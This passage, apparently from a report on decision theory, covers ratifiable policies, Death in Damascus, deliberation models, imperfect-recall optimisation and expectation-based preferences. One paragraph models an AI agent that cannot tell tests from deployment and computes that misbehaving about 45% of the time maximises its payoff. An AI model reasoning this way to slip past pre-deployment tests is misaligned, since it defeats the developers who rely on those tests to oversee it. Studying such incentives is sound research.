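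If both copies must use the same coin, they always take the same box and the real agent always finds it empty. The best policy is then to take neither box, but an agent that expects to follow it also expects $3 to be in a random box. It would gain $0.50 on average by paying for a box if it is the real agent, and it has nothing to gain or lose if it is the simulation, because the real agent will take neither. It therefore takes a box, so the best policy is not ratifiable. Changing the agent's initial beliefs about what it will do does not help, because whatever they are, one of the boxes has at least an even chance of holding the money if the agent is real.

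### Finding the policies that pass

The slope test matters in practice because best policies are hard to compute. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study problems in which an agent forgets what it knew or did, as the driver does. Choosing a policy amounts to maximising a polynomial over a set of probabilities, and any such polynomial can be turned into a problem of this kind. Optimisation researchers call the policies that pass the slope test first-order optima, or Karush–Kuhn–Tucker points.

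Finding a best policy is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is fast on every large instance. Even finding a policy whose payoff is within a tenth of the full payoff range from the best is NP-hard. First-order optima are easier to approximate. According to *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an algorithm can find an approximate one in time polynomial in the size of the problem and 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error. If the error must be exponentially small, this problem is also believed to be hard.

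Tests of AI systems provide one of the applications. Suppose developers test an agent in simulation before deploying it, and it cannot tell a test from the real thing or remember earlier tests. Behaving badly in a test ends the process with a payoff of 0. Once deployed, the agent gets 10 for behaving badly and 1 for behaving well. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, there are at most two tests, each of which goes ahead with probability 4/5 if the process has got that far. If g is the probability of behaving well,

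V = (0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²)(10 − 9g).

The agent's best policy is to behave well about 55% of the time, which is worth about 2.43. Always behaving badly also passes the slope test, but is worth only 2. An agent that expects to fail any later test gains little from passing an earlier one.

Tewolde and colleagues generated 61 problems, the largest with about 23 million nodes in its decision tree. Some involve testing an agent in this way. In others, an agent searches a network for suitable candidates, such as blood donors, but must forget any unsuitable person it has checked, to protect their privacy. The rest are random. They compared three kinds of method:

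- Gurobi, a commercial program that looks for a best policy and can prove that it has found one.
- Gradient methods, which repeatedly adjust the policy in the direction in which V rises fastest.
- Regret matching, which keeps a running total for each act of how much better it would have done than the current policy, and chooses acts in proportion to their positive totals. A variant called RM+ resets negative totals to zero.

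Gurobi finished on only 28% of the problems. Simple gradient descent met the target for first-order optimality on 72%, RM+ on 90% and AMSGrad, a more elaborate gradient method, on 98%. But RM+ tended to find better policies, matching the highest value found by any method on 70% of the problems, compared with 61% for AMSGrad and 44% for gradient descent. The comparison also favored the gradient methods, because they were run with several settings and only the fastest counted, whereas RM+ has no settings to tune.

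First-order methods often, but not always, reached a best policy in the cases where Gurobi could confirm it. On a random problem with about 7,000 nodes, Gurobi found a policy worth 0.53, while the typical run of every other method reached 0.50 or less.

*Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues, 2025) explains part of this performance by proving that RM+, suitably initialised, comes within ε of first-order optimality in O(1/ε⁴) steps. Ordinary regret matching can take exponentially many steps, because a good act may build up a large negative total regret early on, and the algorithm then does not choose that act until the total becomes positive. RM+ avoids this delay by never storing a negative total.

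These guarantees concern how quickly an algorithm reaches a policy that passes, and say nothing about how good the policy is. Tewolde and colleagues construct problems in which every first-order method they tested is likely to do badly. One has the policy value

V = 10(p²⁰ − 0.1)².

V is highest at p = 1, where it is 8.1. But V falls as p rises from 0 to about 0.89, so an algorithm that starts at a random point has roughly an 89% chance of converging to p = 0, where V is only 0.1. In another example, where V = 16p²(1 − p)², the best policy is p = 1/2. Gradient methods find it if they start close enough, but regret matching takes such a large first step that it lands on p = 0 or p = 1. V is 0 at both points, its lowest possible value, and the slope is also zero there, so the algorithm never leaves.

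## What should an agent do when no act or policy is ratifiable?

Whether the man in Damascus decides to stay or leave, he then has reason to do the opposite, so neither pure act is ratifiable. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* asks how both acts can be wrong when he has no third option.

The usual answer is that the man should remain undecided. This works if Death knows only the man's probabilities and responds to them continuously. It can fail if Death foresees which city the man's indecision will lead him to, if somebody punishes indecision, or if Death's response changes abruptly as those probabilities shift.

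### Deliberating towards a stable point

In Skyrms's model of deliberation, an agent begins with probabilities for its own acts. These determine its beliefs about the prediction, and so how good each act looks. The agent compares each act with its present state of indecision, whose value is the average of the acts' values, weighted by their probabilities. It then shifts some probability towards the acts that look better than this average, revises its beliefs about the prediction, and compares again. Deliberation ends when no act looks better than the agent's present state.

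Applying the model to Death in Damascus requires choosing the size of the shifts. Suppose the man adds a twentieth of any advantage a city has over his present state to that city's probability, then rescales the two probabilities so that they add up to 1. Schwarz scores death as −10 and survival as 0, which lowers the earlier figures by 10 but changes no comparison. If the man is 80% inclined to stay and 80% confident that Death is in Damascus, staying is worth −8, fleeing −2 and his present state −6.8. Fleeing has an advantage of 4.8, so he adds 0.24 to its probability. After rescaling, the probability of staying is 0.8/1.24, or about 0.65.

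| Step | Probability of staying | Stay | Flee | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | −8.00 | −2.00 | −6.80 |
| 1 | 0.65 | −6.45 | −3.55 | −5.42 |
| 2 | 0.59 | −5.90 | −4.10 | −5.16 |
| 3 | 0.56 | −5.60 | −4.40 | −5.07 |
| 4 | 0.54 | −5.42 | −4.58 | −5.04 |

The probability of staying approaches 1/2, where all three values are −5. Small steps matter because a man who became certain each time that he would choose the better-looking city would alternate forever between the two certainties.

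The same procedure settles the textbook's problem of the red, green and transparent boxes, in which the agent's leaning kept changing the payoffs. Starting from equal odds, an agent that takes small steps approaches a probability of 2/3 for red and 1/3 for green. Either box then has an expected payoff of £110, and the transparent one pays only £100. (Always taking red would be worth £120, but it is not ratifiable, because green would then pay £130.)

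*Back to ratificationism?* questions the model's assumption that an agent who discovers that an act looks better should become very slightly more confident of taking it. The discovery is evidence of some kind about what the agent will do, but nothing obvious determines the size of the change. The model also does not produce a choice. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) describes this kind of deliberation as irresolute in Death in Damascus, and argues that evidential and causal decision theory are therefore harder to reconcile there than in Newcomb's problem.

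### Credences instead of a choice

*No Regrets* (Arntzenius 2007) accepts that deliberation may end without a choice. The paper starts from the maxim that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting a decision, which causal decision theory can violate in cases like Mary's. In another of Egan's examples, Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing is worth 10 to him if he is not a psychopath and −100 if he is, while not pressing is worth 0. He puts the probability that he is a psychopath at 1%, so the expected value of pressing is 8.9. But most people who would press are psychopaths. Once Johnny is sure he will press, his credence in being one rises to 90%, and the expected value of pressing falls to −89.

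Skyrms's procedure stops when Johnny's credence in being a psychopath is 1/11 and his credence that he will press is 10/99, or about 0.10. Pressing is then worth 0, the same as not pressing. (Arntzenius gives slightly different figures, but these follow from the payoffs and credences in the example.)

Arntzenius tentatively proposes that making a mixed decision just is having certain credences about one's acts at the end of rational deliberation. Decision theory would then evaluate those credences and not the acts, which Arntzenius admits is odd. He rejects the reading on which Johnny should use a chance device to press with probability 0.10. People rarely have such a device, either at hand or in their brains. If Johnny did have one, he would face a different problem, with a separate act for every setting of the device.

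An advantage of the proposal is that suitable credences exist under mild conditions. If there are finitely many acts and states, and the rule for revising credences is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees credences that the rule leaves unchanged. Kakutani's theorem is not needed, because the agent shifts its credences only a little towards better acts, and those shifts vary smoothly. If several sets of credences are stable, an ideally rational agent would have the set with the highest expected payoff.

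Schwarz objects that this proposal leaves out behaviour. Schwarz wants decision theory to provide something like instructions for building an ideal agent, and a credence of 1/2 in going to each city doesn't determine where the agent goes. One could add a rule that the agent performs an act once it is certain that it will. But that rule covers only problems with a ratifiable pure act, and the proposal was a response to problems without one.

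### When the predictor foresees how indecision ends

Suppose, then, that indecision does lead to an act, and that chance determines which one from the agent's point of view. Skyrms warns against assuming that this always provides a ratifiable option. In one example, a mean demon predicts which of two acts an agent will take. The agent loses 50 if it takes the first act as predicted, 100 if it takes the second as predicted, and nothing if the prediction is wrong. If the agent can randomise freely and secretly, it does well to take the first act with probability 2/3, since its expected loss is then about 33 whichever act the demon predicts. But randomising might itself reduce the agent's payoff, or the demon might predict that the agent will randomise, or even how the randomisation will turn out.

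Schwarz develops the last possibility. Suppose Death foresees where the man will go, however he ends up there. An undecided man is then certain to die, so indecision is worth −10. Skyrms's average of −5 is wrong because it includes cases that never happen, in which the man and Death end up in different cities. But the man does not know where Death is, so if he decided on either Aleppo or Damascus instead, holding the prediction fixed, he would have a 50% chance of survival, which is worth −5. He therefore prefers either pure act to indecision, and once he has chosen one he prefers the other.

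*A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* (Plommer 2015) makes the same objection and uses a bet to explain why the average is wrong. Tom and Tim are brothers from a pet shelter, equally likely to be both cats or both dogs. An even bet of $100 on Tim's species is fair, whichever side one takes. But someone who must bet on "dog" if Tom is a cat and on "cat" if Tom is a dog is sure to lose, although averaging the values of the two fair bets gives 0. The average is wrong because Tom's species, which determines the bet, is correlated with Tim's, which determines whether the bet wins. Similarly, when Death foresees the outcome, the man's eventual act is correlated with Death's location.

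The error can be large. In one of Plommer's examples, a game-show host puts $100 in whichever of two boxes, A or B, he expects the contestant not to open, and box A always pays an extra $10. Skyrms's procedure ends with a probability of 11/20 of opening box A, when each box looks worth $55. But if the host foresees which box the contestant will open, the contestant never gets the $100. The contestant then gets $10 with probability 11/20 and nothing otherwise, for an expected payoff of $5.50.

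Plommer also proves that no other mixture helps. Take two acts A and B, neither of them ratifiable, and let M be the policy of taking A with probability p. As before, U(B | A) is the expected payoff of B, given the beliefs the agent would have on learning that it does A. Suppose an act is equally good evidence about the prediction whether the agent chose it outright or arrived at it through M. Then

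U(M | M) = p × U(A | A) + (1 − p) × U(B | B)

U(A | M) = p × U(A | A) + (1 − p) × U(A | B).

The second value exceeds the first by (1 − p) × (U(A | B) − U(B | B)). This difference is positive for every p below 1, because B is not ratifiable and so A is better than B given B. An agent that expects to follow M would therefore rather take A for certain. By the same argument, it would rather take B for certain.

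This does not contradict the theorem that every continuous problem has a ratifiable policy. In Bell and colleagues' model, the predictor responds to the policy, and the draw from the policy is independent of that response, so one can calculate V(π) by averaging the act values. If one applied their definition here anyway, one would compare only the two cities and hold Death's location fixed. The even mixture would then pass, since each city is worth −5. It fails when one compares the mixture itself with each city.

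In Schwarz's more vivid version of the problem, Death predicts pure choices with 60% success but always foresees the outcome of indecision. Choosing a city outright is then worth −6, and remaining undecided is worth −10. Either pure choice gives the man a 40% chance of survival, but once he has made it, he thinks the other city would have given him 60%. No option is ratifiable, but always going to Aleppo and always staying in Damascus are tied as the best policies.

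### Whether indecision is an option

Gallow, in a comment on Schwarz's post, replies that an equilibrium exists however one lists the options. If indecision is a third option, worth −10 wherever Death is, Brouwer's theorem still applies, and the only equilibrium gives probability 0 to indecision and 1/2 to each city. But a man in that state is undecided between the cities, which is what the third option was, so the theory would both require him to be undecided and forbid it. Gallow concludes that anyone who accepts deliberational causal decision theory should not count indecision as an option, and regards the theory's sensitivity to whether indecision is counted as a reason to be unhappy with the theory.

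Schwarz agrees that indecision is not a further option, but thinks it can still be the solution to a decision problem, in which case any theory that recommends it must take its disadvantages into account. The state that gives each city probability 1/2 is an equilibrium only if one values it as the average of the two pure acts. If one values it at −10 throughout, both the contradiction and the equilibrium disappear. I think Schwarz has the stronger argument, because Brouwer's theorem guarantees that any continuous rule has a fixed point, but doesn't show that the rule values indecision correctly.

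Arntzenius might reply that if indecision is only a set of credences, nobody can foresee how it will resolve. Schwarz answers with a case in which Death has a sister. Death again predicts the man's acts with 60% success, and the sister kills the man if he ends up unsure what he will do. He would surely do better to just pick a city than to deliberate until he is unsure, yet neither city is ratifiable.

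Arntzenius would exclude a sister who strikes at the slightest doubt, because the proof that stable credences exist requires everyone to respond continuously to the agent's credences. But she could also punish doubt gradually. Let p be the probability of staying, and suppose the sister strikes with probability 4p(1 − p), which is 0 if the man is certain and 1 if he is evenly divided. Suppose also that Death goes to Damascus with probability 0.4 + 0.2p, so that he is right 60% of the time about a man who is certain. Both responses are now continuous, and the only ratifiable policy is p = 1/2. At every other p, the sister may spare the man, and he would do better in the city he is less inclined towards. But at p = 1/2 she always strikes, which makes this the worst policy, worth −10 compared with −6 for either pure policy.

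### Death with a rule for ties

Discontinuity causes a separate problem, even if nobody foresees how the man's indecision will end or punishes him for it. Suppose Death reads only the man's probabilities, goes to the likelier city, and breaks ties in favour of Damascus.

| Probability of staying | Death goes to | Stay | Flee | Policy value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p below 1/2 | Aleppo | 0 | −10 | −10(1 − p) |
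| p at least 1/2 | Damascus | −10 | 0 | −10p |

The best policy is the even mixture, p = 1/2, which has a value of −5. But no policy is ratifiable, since each gives positive probability to going to the city where Death is waiting. As with the poisoned wine, a best policy still exists because the policy value is continuous in p, even though the act values jump.

Deliberation by small steps never settles here. With the step size used above, a man who starts at 0.5 moves to 0.4, then to about 0.54, 0.42 and 0.55. Smaller steps would narrow the swings but not end them.

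The result depends entirely on what Death does at p = 1/2. If he broke the tie by tossing a fair coin, both cities would be worth −5 and the even mixture would be ratifiable. Plommer describes a game-show host with a similar rule, who reads only the contestant's probability of opening box A. He puts the $100 in box B if that probability is above 11/20 and in box A if it is below. At exactly 11/20, he puts it in box A with probability 9/20. Both boxes are then worth $55, so opening box A with probability 11/20 is ratifiable.

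Some policies do better than this one, however. A contestant who opens box A with probability 0.54 has an expected payoff of $59.40, because the money is certain to be in box A. As the probability rises toward 11/20, the expected payoff approaches $60.50 without reaching it. So this problem has a ratifiable policy but no best one, the reverse of the case with Death's tie-breaking rule.

### Filling in the jump

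A general repair is to replace each jump with all the values between its ends. Kakutani's theorem then applies to the result, which is why it is sometimes called the Kakutani closure. Let d be the probability that Death goes to Damascus. Under the tie-breaking rule, d is 0 when p is below 1/2 and 1 otherwise, so the repair allows d to take any value from 0 to 1 when p is exactly 1/2.

1. Add the limits. As p approaches 1/2 from below, d stays at 0, so allow d = 0 as well as d = 1 when p is exactly 1/2.
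2. Add everything in between. When p is 1/2, allow any d from 0 to 1.

A solution is now a pair (p, d) such that d is one of the values allowed at p, and the man's policy sends him only to cities that are best given d. Filling in the jump restores the closed graph that Kakutani's theorem requires, so a solution must exist. Here the solution is p = 1/2 and d = 1/2, which makes both cities worth −5.

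The real Death still goes to Damascus when p is exactly 1/2, so a man who knew that his probability was exactly 1/2 should still flee. The solution makes more sense if there is a small error. Suppose the man aims at 1/2 but misses by an amount he doesn't know, drawn uniformly from −0.01 to 0.01. Exact ties then have probability zero, and the man is right to believe that Death is equally likely to be in either city. His policy is worth −5.05, almost as much as the even mixture. Small errors in Death's reading of p would have a similar effect.

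Arntzenius thinks perfectly sharp responses are physically impossible, because the laws of physics are very plausibly continuous. If so, the jump is an idealisation of a steep slope, and the filled-in version may be the more accurate description. But the man must still set p precisely. If Death misreads p by at most 0.01, he will always be in Damascus when the man stays there with probability 0.52.

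A solution of the filled-in problem can also be a terrible policy in the original one. In one of Halpern's examples, a predictor puts $1,000 in a blue box if the agent is certain to take the red box, and in the red box otherwise. Filling in the jump makes always taking red a solution, assuming the money is at least as likely to be in the red box as in the blue. In the original problem, an agent that always takes red gets nothing, while one that takes red with probability 0.999 expects $999. An agent therefore has to check whether the real environment treats that exact policy the same way as nearby policies before adopting such a solution.

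The repair does not help if Death can foresee how the agent's indecision will end. The difficulty then comes from the correlation between the draw and the prediction, and it remains even if every payoff is continuous.

### Fallback answers

Schwarz lists several possible responses to cases with no equilibrium but doesn't settle on one. A useful test is the case where Death predicts pure choices with 60% success and indecision with certainty, with torture added as a third option worth −20 whatever Death predicted. A good answer should at least rule out torture, and should preferably favour choosing a city (−6) over remaining undecided (−10).

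One answer is to keep requiring ratifiability and accept that the man is in a rational dilemma, where every option is forbidden. This makes going to Aleppo just as impermissible as choosing torture. Plommer rejects this answer, arguing that "ought" implies "can", so ratifiability cannot be a constraint on rational choice if no decision is ratifiable.

Another response is to apply the requirement only in problems where some act or policy satisfies it. In other problems, decision theory would neither forbid nor permit anything. This spares the man a charge of irrationality he cannot avoid, but it also leaves him with no objection to the torture. A third is to say that the norms of rationality become indeterminate, so that going to Aleppo is neither determinately permitted nor determinately forbidden. Torture could still be determinately forbidden, if every reasonable way of making the norms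 precise rules it out. But the man would have no guidance on whether to choose a city or remain undecided.

An agent with no ratifiable option could follow a backup rule. Skyrms suggests that an agent who can see that no decision is ratifiable may as well take the act with the highest current expected payoff, as Rabinowicz recommends, and accept the regret. Plommer tentatively prefers Joyce's view that the agent should deliberate until it reaches the stable point, and may then pick either act. The agent should deliberate that far because it would contradict itself if it expected to maximise expected payoff but also thought it might take an act that looks inferior. Joyce also permits mixtures of the acts, but Plommer rejects them when the predictor foresees their outcome, because they are then worse than either pure act.

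On Plommer's version, the man picks a city and has a 40% chance of survival. But as soon as he settles on Aleppo, Damascus looks better. To go through with his choice, he has to act before he takes account of his own decision, or else ignore the evidence it provides.

A simpler backup rule is to choose the option with the highest expected payoff given that one chooses it. This rule also favours a city over indecision and indecision over torture. But it recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, so a causal decision theorist would have to explain why it is a good guide only when no option is ratifiable.

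Schwarz's last suggestion is to evaluate groups of acts before single acts, as in "Dionysos in Damascus". The agent finds every group that is ratifiable as a group, selects the best one, and discards all acts outside it. If indecision among the remaining acts is stable, that indecision is the solution. Otherwise, any of the remaining acts is permissible. Given that the man will go to one of the two cities, each city is worth about −5, which is far better than torture, so he discards torture. Indecision between the cities is not stable, so he may choose either.

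On this proposal, a group's value is the average of its members' values. A plain average depends on how one counts acts, since it changes if staying at one inn in Damascus and staying at another count as two acts instead of one.

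## What happens when the right act depends on the policy's own value?

In the problems so far, predictors and twins responded to the probabilities of the agent's acts. A charity or an investor may care instead about the value of the agent's policy, which is how well off the agent is going to be. Suppose a foundation for poor artists pays a grant of 10 − v, where v is the value of the artist's policy, including the grant itself. If the artist is sure to apply, then v = 10 − v, and the only solution is v = 5.

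In general, let act a pay f_a(v), where v is the value of the agent's own policy. The value of a policy π then has to solve

v = the sum, over all acts a, of π(a) × f_a(v).

A solution is a self-consistent value v for π, meaning that if the acts have the payoffs they would have under a policy worth v, then π is worth exactly v. In Newcomb's problem we can calculate V(π) directly from the probabilities, but here the equation defines it only implicitly and may have no solution or several.

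### Ratifiable values

A policy with self-consistent value v is ratifiable if it uses only acts with the highest f_a(v). Let h(v) be the largest of the f_a(v). If the policy is ratifiable, v is an average of payoffs that all equal h(v), so v = h(v). Conversely, if v = h(v), then some act a has f_a(v) = v, and always taking that act is a ratifiable policy with value v. The ratifiable values are therefore the fixed points of h, and we can find them without considering mixed policies.

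Now suppose that there are finitely many acts, that every f_a is continuous, and that there are finite numbers L and U such that if v lies between them, so does every payoff. Three things follow for values of v between L and U.

1. *There is a ratifiable value.* Since h is the largest of finitely many continuous functions, it is continuous. It is at least L at L and at most U at U. So h(v) − v starts at zero or above and ends at zero or below, and must equal zero somewhere.
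2. *No policy is worth more than the largest ratifiable value.* Suppose some policy has self-consistent value w. Then w is an average of the payoffs f_a(w), so it is at most h(w). This makes h(v) − v at least zero at w and at most zero at U, so h has a fixed point at w or above it.
3. *A pure policy is worth that much.* At the largest fixed point v*, some act pays exactly v*, and an agent that always takes it has a ratifiable policy worth v*. (A largest fixed point exists because h is continuous, so a limit of fixed points is also a fixed point.)

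The best policy is thus ratifiable, unlike the best policy in Newcomb's problem, and the agent does not need to randomise. The difference is that nobody here can penalise the agent merely for choosing the better-paying act. If an act pays more than v when the policy's value is v, switching to that act makes a value above v possible.

Giving Newcomb's predictor less information can change which policy is best. In Bell and colleagues' version, a policy that one-boxes with probability p has value 5 + 5p. Suppose the predictor sees only the policy's value v and infers p from it, filling the opaque box with probability (v − 5)/5, limited to the range 0 to 1. Always two-boxing then has two self-consistent values, 5 with an empty box and 15 with a full one. In the second case, the predictor sees a high value and mistakes the two-boxer for a one-boxer. No other policy can reach 15, so two-boxing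 has the highest possible value. In the original problem, one-boxing is best because the predictor can distinguish one-boxers from two-boxers with high values.

### Bellman's equation as an easy case

Ordinary sequential decisions also have payoffs that depend on the policy's value. Suppose an agent faces the same choice at every step, act a earns r_a immediately, and the agent discounts the future by γ. Then

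f_a(v) = r_a + γv,

and v = h(v) is Bellman's optimality equation for a problem with one state. Each policy has exactly one value, its average reward divided by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.9, for example, always earning 1 is worth 10 and always earning 0.8 is worth 8.

This case is easy because raising v by 1 raises each payoff by only γ. If the agent begins with a wrong guess about v and recalculates, the error shrinks by a factor of γ each time. Starting from 0, the policy that always earns 1 gives 1, then 1.9, then 2.71, and so on towards 10. Also, v adds the same amount to every act, so the agent can rank the acts without knowing it. (With several states, acts lead to different futures and the ranking does depend on the values, but the errors still shrink.)

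The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) calls a problem well-posed if each policy's equation has exactly one solution, and treats this as the minimum requirement for comparing policies. Discounting is one way to guarantee it. Peng, Stachurski and Yang (2026), in *Dynamic Programming without Contractivity*, show that much of the standard theory still holds without discounting if, for every policy, recalculation from any starting guess converges to a single solution. Their framework also requires that a higher v never lowers a payoff. The foundation's grant violates this requirement because it shrinks as the artist's prospects improve.

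For a single decision, a simpler condition covers both the grant and the discounted case. Suppose every f_a is continuous and f_a(v) − v always falls as v rises, so no payoff rises as fast as v. Then each policy has just one self-consistent value, because an average of falling functions also falls and can cross zero only once. The same goes for h, so there is only one ratifiable value. A mixed policy has a value between those of the acts it mixes.

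### Policies that have no value

If the foundation replaces its sliding scale with a cut-off, applying for a grant (act A) pays 10 when v is below 5 and nothing otherwise. Taking a job (act B) pays 4.

The policy of always applying has no self-consistent value. If the policy is worth less than 5, the grant pays 10, so the policy is worth 10. If the policy is worth 5 or more, the grant pays nothing, so the policy is worth 0.

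An artist who applies with probability p fares better if p is small. As long as v is below 5,

v = 10p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 6p,

and this is below 5 exactly when p is below 1/6. For larger p, the formula gives 5 or more, which contradicts the assumption. Assuming instead that v is at least 5 gives 4(1 − p), which is at most 4. So policies with p below 1/6 have one value each, and all the others have none.

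The values approach 5 as p approaches 1/6, but no policy is worth 5. For instance, an artist who applies with probability 0.16 has a policy worth 4.96. The policy at p = 1/6 has no value, so we cannot call it worse than its neighbours, whereas the policy at the threshold in the strict-threshold version of Newcomb's problem was a bad one. No policy is ratifiable either. Every policy with a value is worth less than 5, so applying pays 10 and the job pays 4, yet all these policies choose the job with probability greater than 5/6.

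Small errors by the foundation would remove the difficulty. Suppose its estimate of v is off by an amount drawn uniformly from −0.1 to 0.1. It then always pays the grant if v is below 4.9 and never pays it if v is above 5.1. In between, the expected grant is 50(5.1 − v), which equals 5 at v = 5, so always applying is worth 5. The job pays 4, so this policy is ratifiable, and it is also the best one. Filling in the jump, as one can do for Death's tie-breaking rule, gives the same answer.

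When the line is steep, repeated recalculation no longer finds the value. An artist who guesses that always applying is worth 4.99 would calculate an expected grant of 5.5, then 0, then 10, and would keep alternating between 0 and 10. The equation has exactly one solution, so the problem is well-posed, but it lacks the convergence that Peng and colleagues require. Moving only a hundredth of the way towards each new figure does converge to 5.

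The artist also gains very little from applying with certainty. Under the same small errors, raising the probability of applying from 0.15 to 0.5 raises the policy's value only from 4.9 to about 4.98. Most of the extra applications just lower the chance that each one succeeds.

### Policies that have several values

Investors often prefer people who are already doing well. Suppose act A is to start a company, and investors back only founders whose prospects are worth at least 5. Then A pays 10 if v is at least 5 and 2 otherwise. Act B is again a job that pays 4.

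The founder's policy of always starting the company has two self-consistent values, 2 and 10. If investors think it is worth 2, they stay away and it is worth 2, but if they think it is worth 10, they invest and it is worth 10. More generally, a policy of starting the company with probability p has the self-consistent value 4 − 2p, and if p is at least 1/6, it also has the self-consistent value 4 + 6p.

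The policy therefore does not determine a single value, and we cannot say which policy is best without a rule for selecting among the possible values. If each policy gets its highest value, the founder should always start the company, which is then worth 10. If each gets its lowest, starting the company is worth 2 and the founder should take the job. The right rule depends on what investors actually believe, and such beliefs can be self-fulfilling.

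Whether a policy is ratifiable now also depends on its value. Starting the company is ratifiable at 10, where the job pays less, but not at 2, where the job pays more. Taking the job is ratifiable at its only value, 4.

Smoothing the jump makes the payoffs continuous in v, but in this case the highest value of a policy still jumps as p changes. Suppose investors misjudge v by up to 0.1, in the way the foundation did. Always starting the company then has a third self-consistent value, about 4.97, at which investors back the founder a little over a third of the time. The highest value of a policy is about 3.6 just below p = 0.183 and 5.1 just above it. Continuous payoffs guarantee that some policy reaches the highest value, but they do not make V continuous in the policy.

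The two examples fail in opposite ways because the payoff falls at the cut-off in one and rises in the other. A sudden fall can skip over the point where payoff and value are equal. This can't happen if every payoff rises with v or stays level, because Alfred Tarski proved that any function that never decreases and maps a bounded interval into itself has a fixed point, however many jumps it has. Each policy then has at least one value, and possibly several, and the largest ratifiable value is still the highest that any policy can have.

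### Expectations as part of the payoff

Economists have studied a related problem in which the agent's own state of mind responds to her policy. People enjoy looking forward to things and are disappointed when those things fall short. Kőszegi (2010), in *Utility from anticipation and personal equilibrium*, models a person who forms expectations in one period and acts in the next. Her utility depends on both, and her expectations must be correct given how she will behave. In a personal equilibrium, she expects to follow a certain plan and, given that expectation, no other plan would be better for her. This is the same condition as ratifiability, except that her expectations take the place of the predictor.

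One of Kőszegi's examples describes a restaurant-goer.

| | Expected a light meal | Expected a rich meal |
|---|---|---|
| Eats a light meal | 2 | 0 |
| Eats a rich meal | 3 | 1 |

The rich meal is worth 1 more to her than the light one whatever she expected, much as two-boxing pays more in Newcomb's problem whatever was predicted. Expecting and eating the light meal would be worth 2, but she knows that if she expected it, she would order the rich one. The only personal equilibrium is therefore to expect and eat the rich meal, which is worth 1. She gets the worse outcome even though her preferences are the same in both periods, because her expectations are already fixed when she orders and so she ignores the effect of her choice on them.

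Options the person never takes can also matter. In another of Kőszegi's examples, an athlete recovering from knee surgery has up to four ways to train. Each row of the table gives her utility from the four acts under one expectation.

| Expected | Uses a trainer | Trains hard alone | Does not train | Trains half-heartedly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To use a trainer | 12 | 13 | 10 | 11 |
| To train hard alone | 14 | 16 | 15 | 17 |
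| Not to train | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| To train half-heartedly | 10 | 7 | 9 | 8 |

If no trainer is available, the only pure plan she would carry out is not to train, which is worth 4. If she expected to train hard, she would be tempted to train half-heartedly, and if she expected to train half-heartedly, she would give up. If a trainer is available but half-hearted training is not, the only pure plan she would carry out is to train hard alone, which is worth 16. She does not use the trainer, but having the option stops her from settling into not training, because if she expected not to train, she would prefer to use the trainer.

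With all four options, no pure plan is a personal equilibrium. If she expects to use the trainer, she wants to train alone. If she expects to train alone, she wants to train half-heartedly, and if she expects to train half-heartedly or not at all, she wants to use the trainer. Kőszegi proves that a personal equilibrium exists if the person can also choose any mixture of her options, for much the same reason that the man in Damascus needs mixed policies.

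### Deciding late and committing early

Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, apply this idea to buying and risk-taking. They assume that people compare what they get with what they expected, and that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. Let U(F, G) be the expected utility of someone who chooses the lottery F after expecting the lottery G, where a certain outcome counts as a lottery with one prize. The person compares each outcome of F with every possible outcome of G, and the resulting feeling of gain or loss is weighted by the latter outcome's probability under G. Kőszegi and Rabin's *Web Appendix for “Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans”* gives short tests for three solution concepts that match ones already introduced in this report.

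| Name in economics | Test for F | Corresponding policy |
|---|---|---|
| Personal equilibrium | U(F, F) is at least U(F′, F) for every available F′ | Ratifiable |
| Preferred personal equilibrium | F has the highest U(F, F) of all personal equilibria | Best ratifiable |
| Choice-acclimating personal equilibrium | U(F, F) is at least U(F′, F′) for every available F′ | Best |

*Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2007) introduced the choice-acclimating version. It suits someone who commits to a choice long before the outcome, so her expectations have time to adjust to that choice. The other two suit someone who knows the decision is coming but makes it only shortly before the outcome.

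Insurance shows how the solution concepts can give different answers. In an example from the 2007 paper, a person has a 50% chance of losing $100 and can insure against it for $55. To get definite numbers, suppose that each dollar gained relative to expectations adds 1 to her utility and each dollar lost subtracts 2, in addition to the utility of the money itself. The table also includes a premium of $70.

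| | Expected to insure | Expected to take the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Insures for $55 | −55 | −87.5 |
| Takes the risk (premium $55) | −67.5 | −75 |
| Insures for $70 | −70 | −125 |
| Takes the risk (premium $70) | −45 | −75 |

At $55, both plans are personal equilibria. If she expected to pay the premium, paying it doesn't feel like a loss, but taking the risk could lead to one. If she expected to take the risk, paying the premium feels like a loss half the time. Insuring is the preferred equilibrium because it gives her −55, which is better than the −75 from taking the risk.

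At a premium of $70, expecting insurance and buying it (−70) is still better than expecting the risk and taking it (−75). But a person who expects to insure would rather save the premium at the last moment, so taking the risk is the only personal equilibrium. A person who can sign the contract well in advance should therefore do so, because they will not insure if they decide on the day.

Kőszegi and Rabin originally argued that people can choose their favourite plan among those they would carry out, which makes the preferred equilibrium the natural prediction. This gives a selection rule for situations like the one at $55. It does not solve the founder's problem, because the founder had one plan with two values, while in their model U(F, F) gives each plan a definite value and the person only has to choose among plans.

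The economists who proposed the rule have also raised doubts about it. Kőszegi observes that a pessimistic person may be unable to become optimistic just because it would make her happier. The web appendix adds that changing plans can itself be painful. If somebody has long expected to own a pair of shoes, giving them up in her plans already feels like a loss, so she may stay with a plan that she would not choose if she were starting fresh. The preferred equilibrium makes most sense if she can form her plan early, when changing it causes her no pain.

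Kőszegi and Rabin (2009), in *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans*, find a similar gap in saving decisions between the best plan and the best credible plan. Their consumer's best plan may be to spend equally in two periods. But if news about today's spending affects her more than news about tomorrow's, she will want to surprise herself by spending a little extra today. Without a way to commit, she cannot expect to keep to the equal plan and may end up spending too much early.

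### When the value is the only thing that matters

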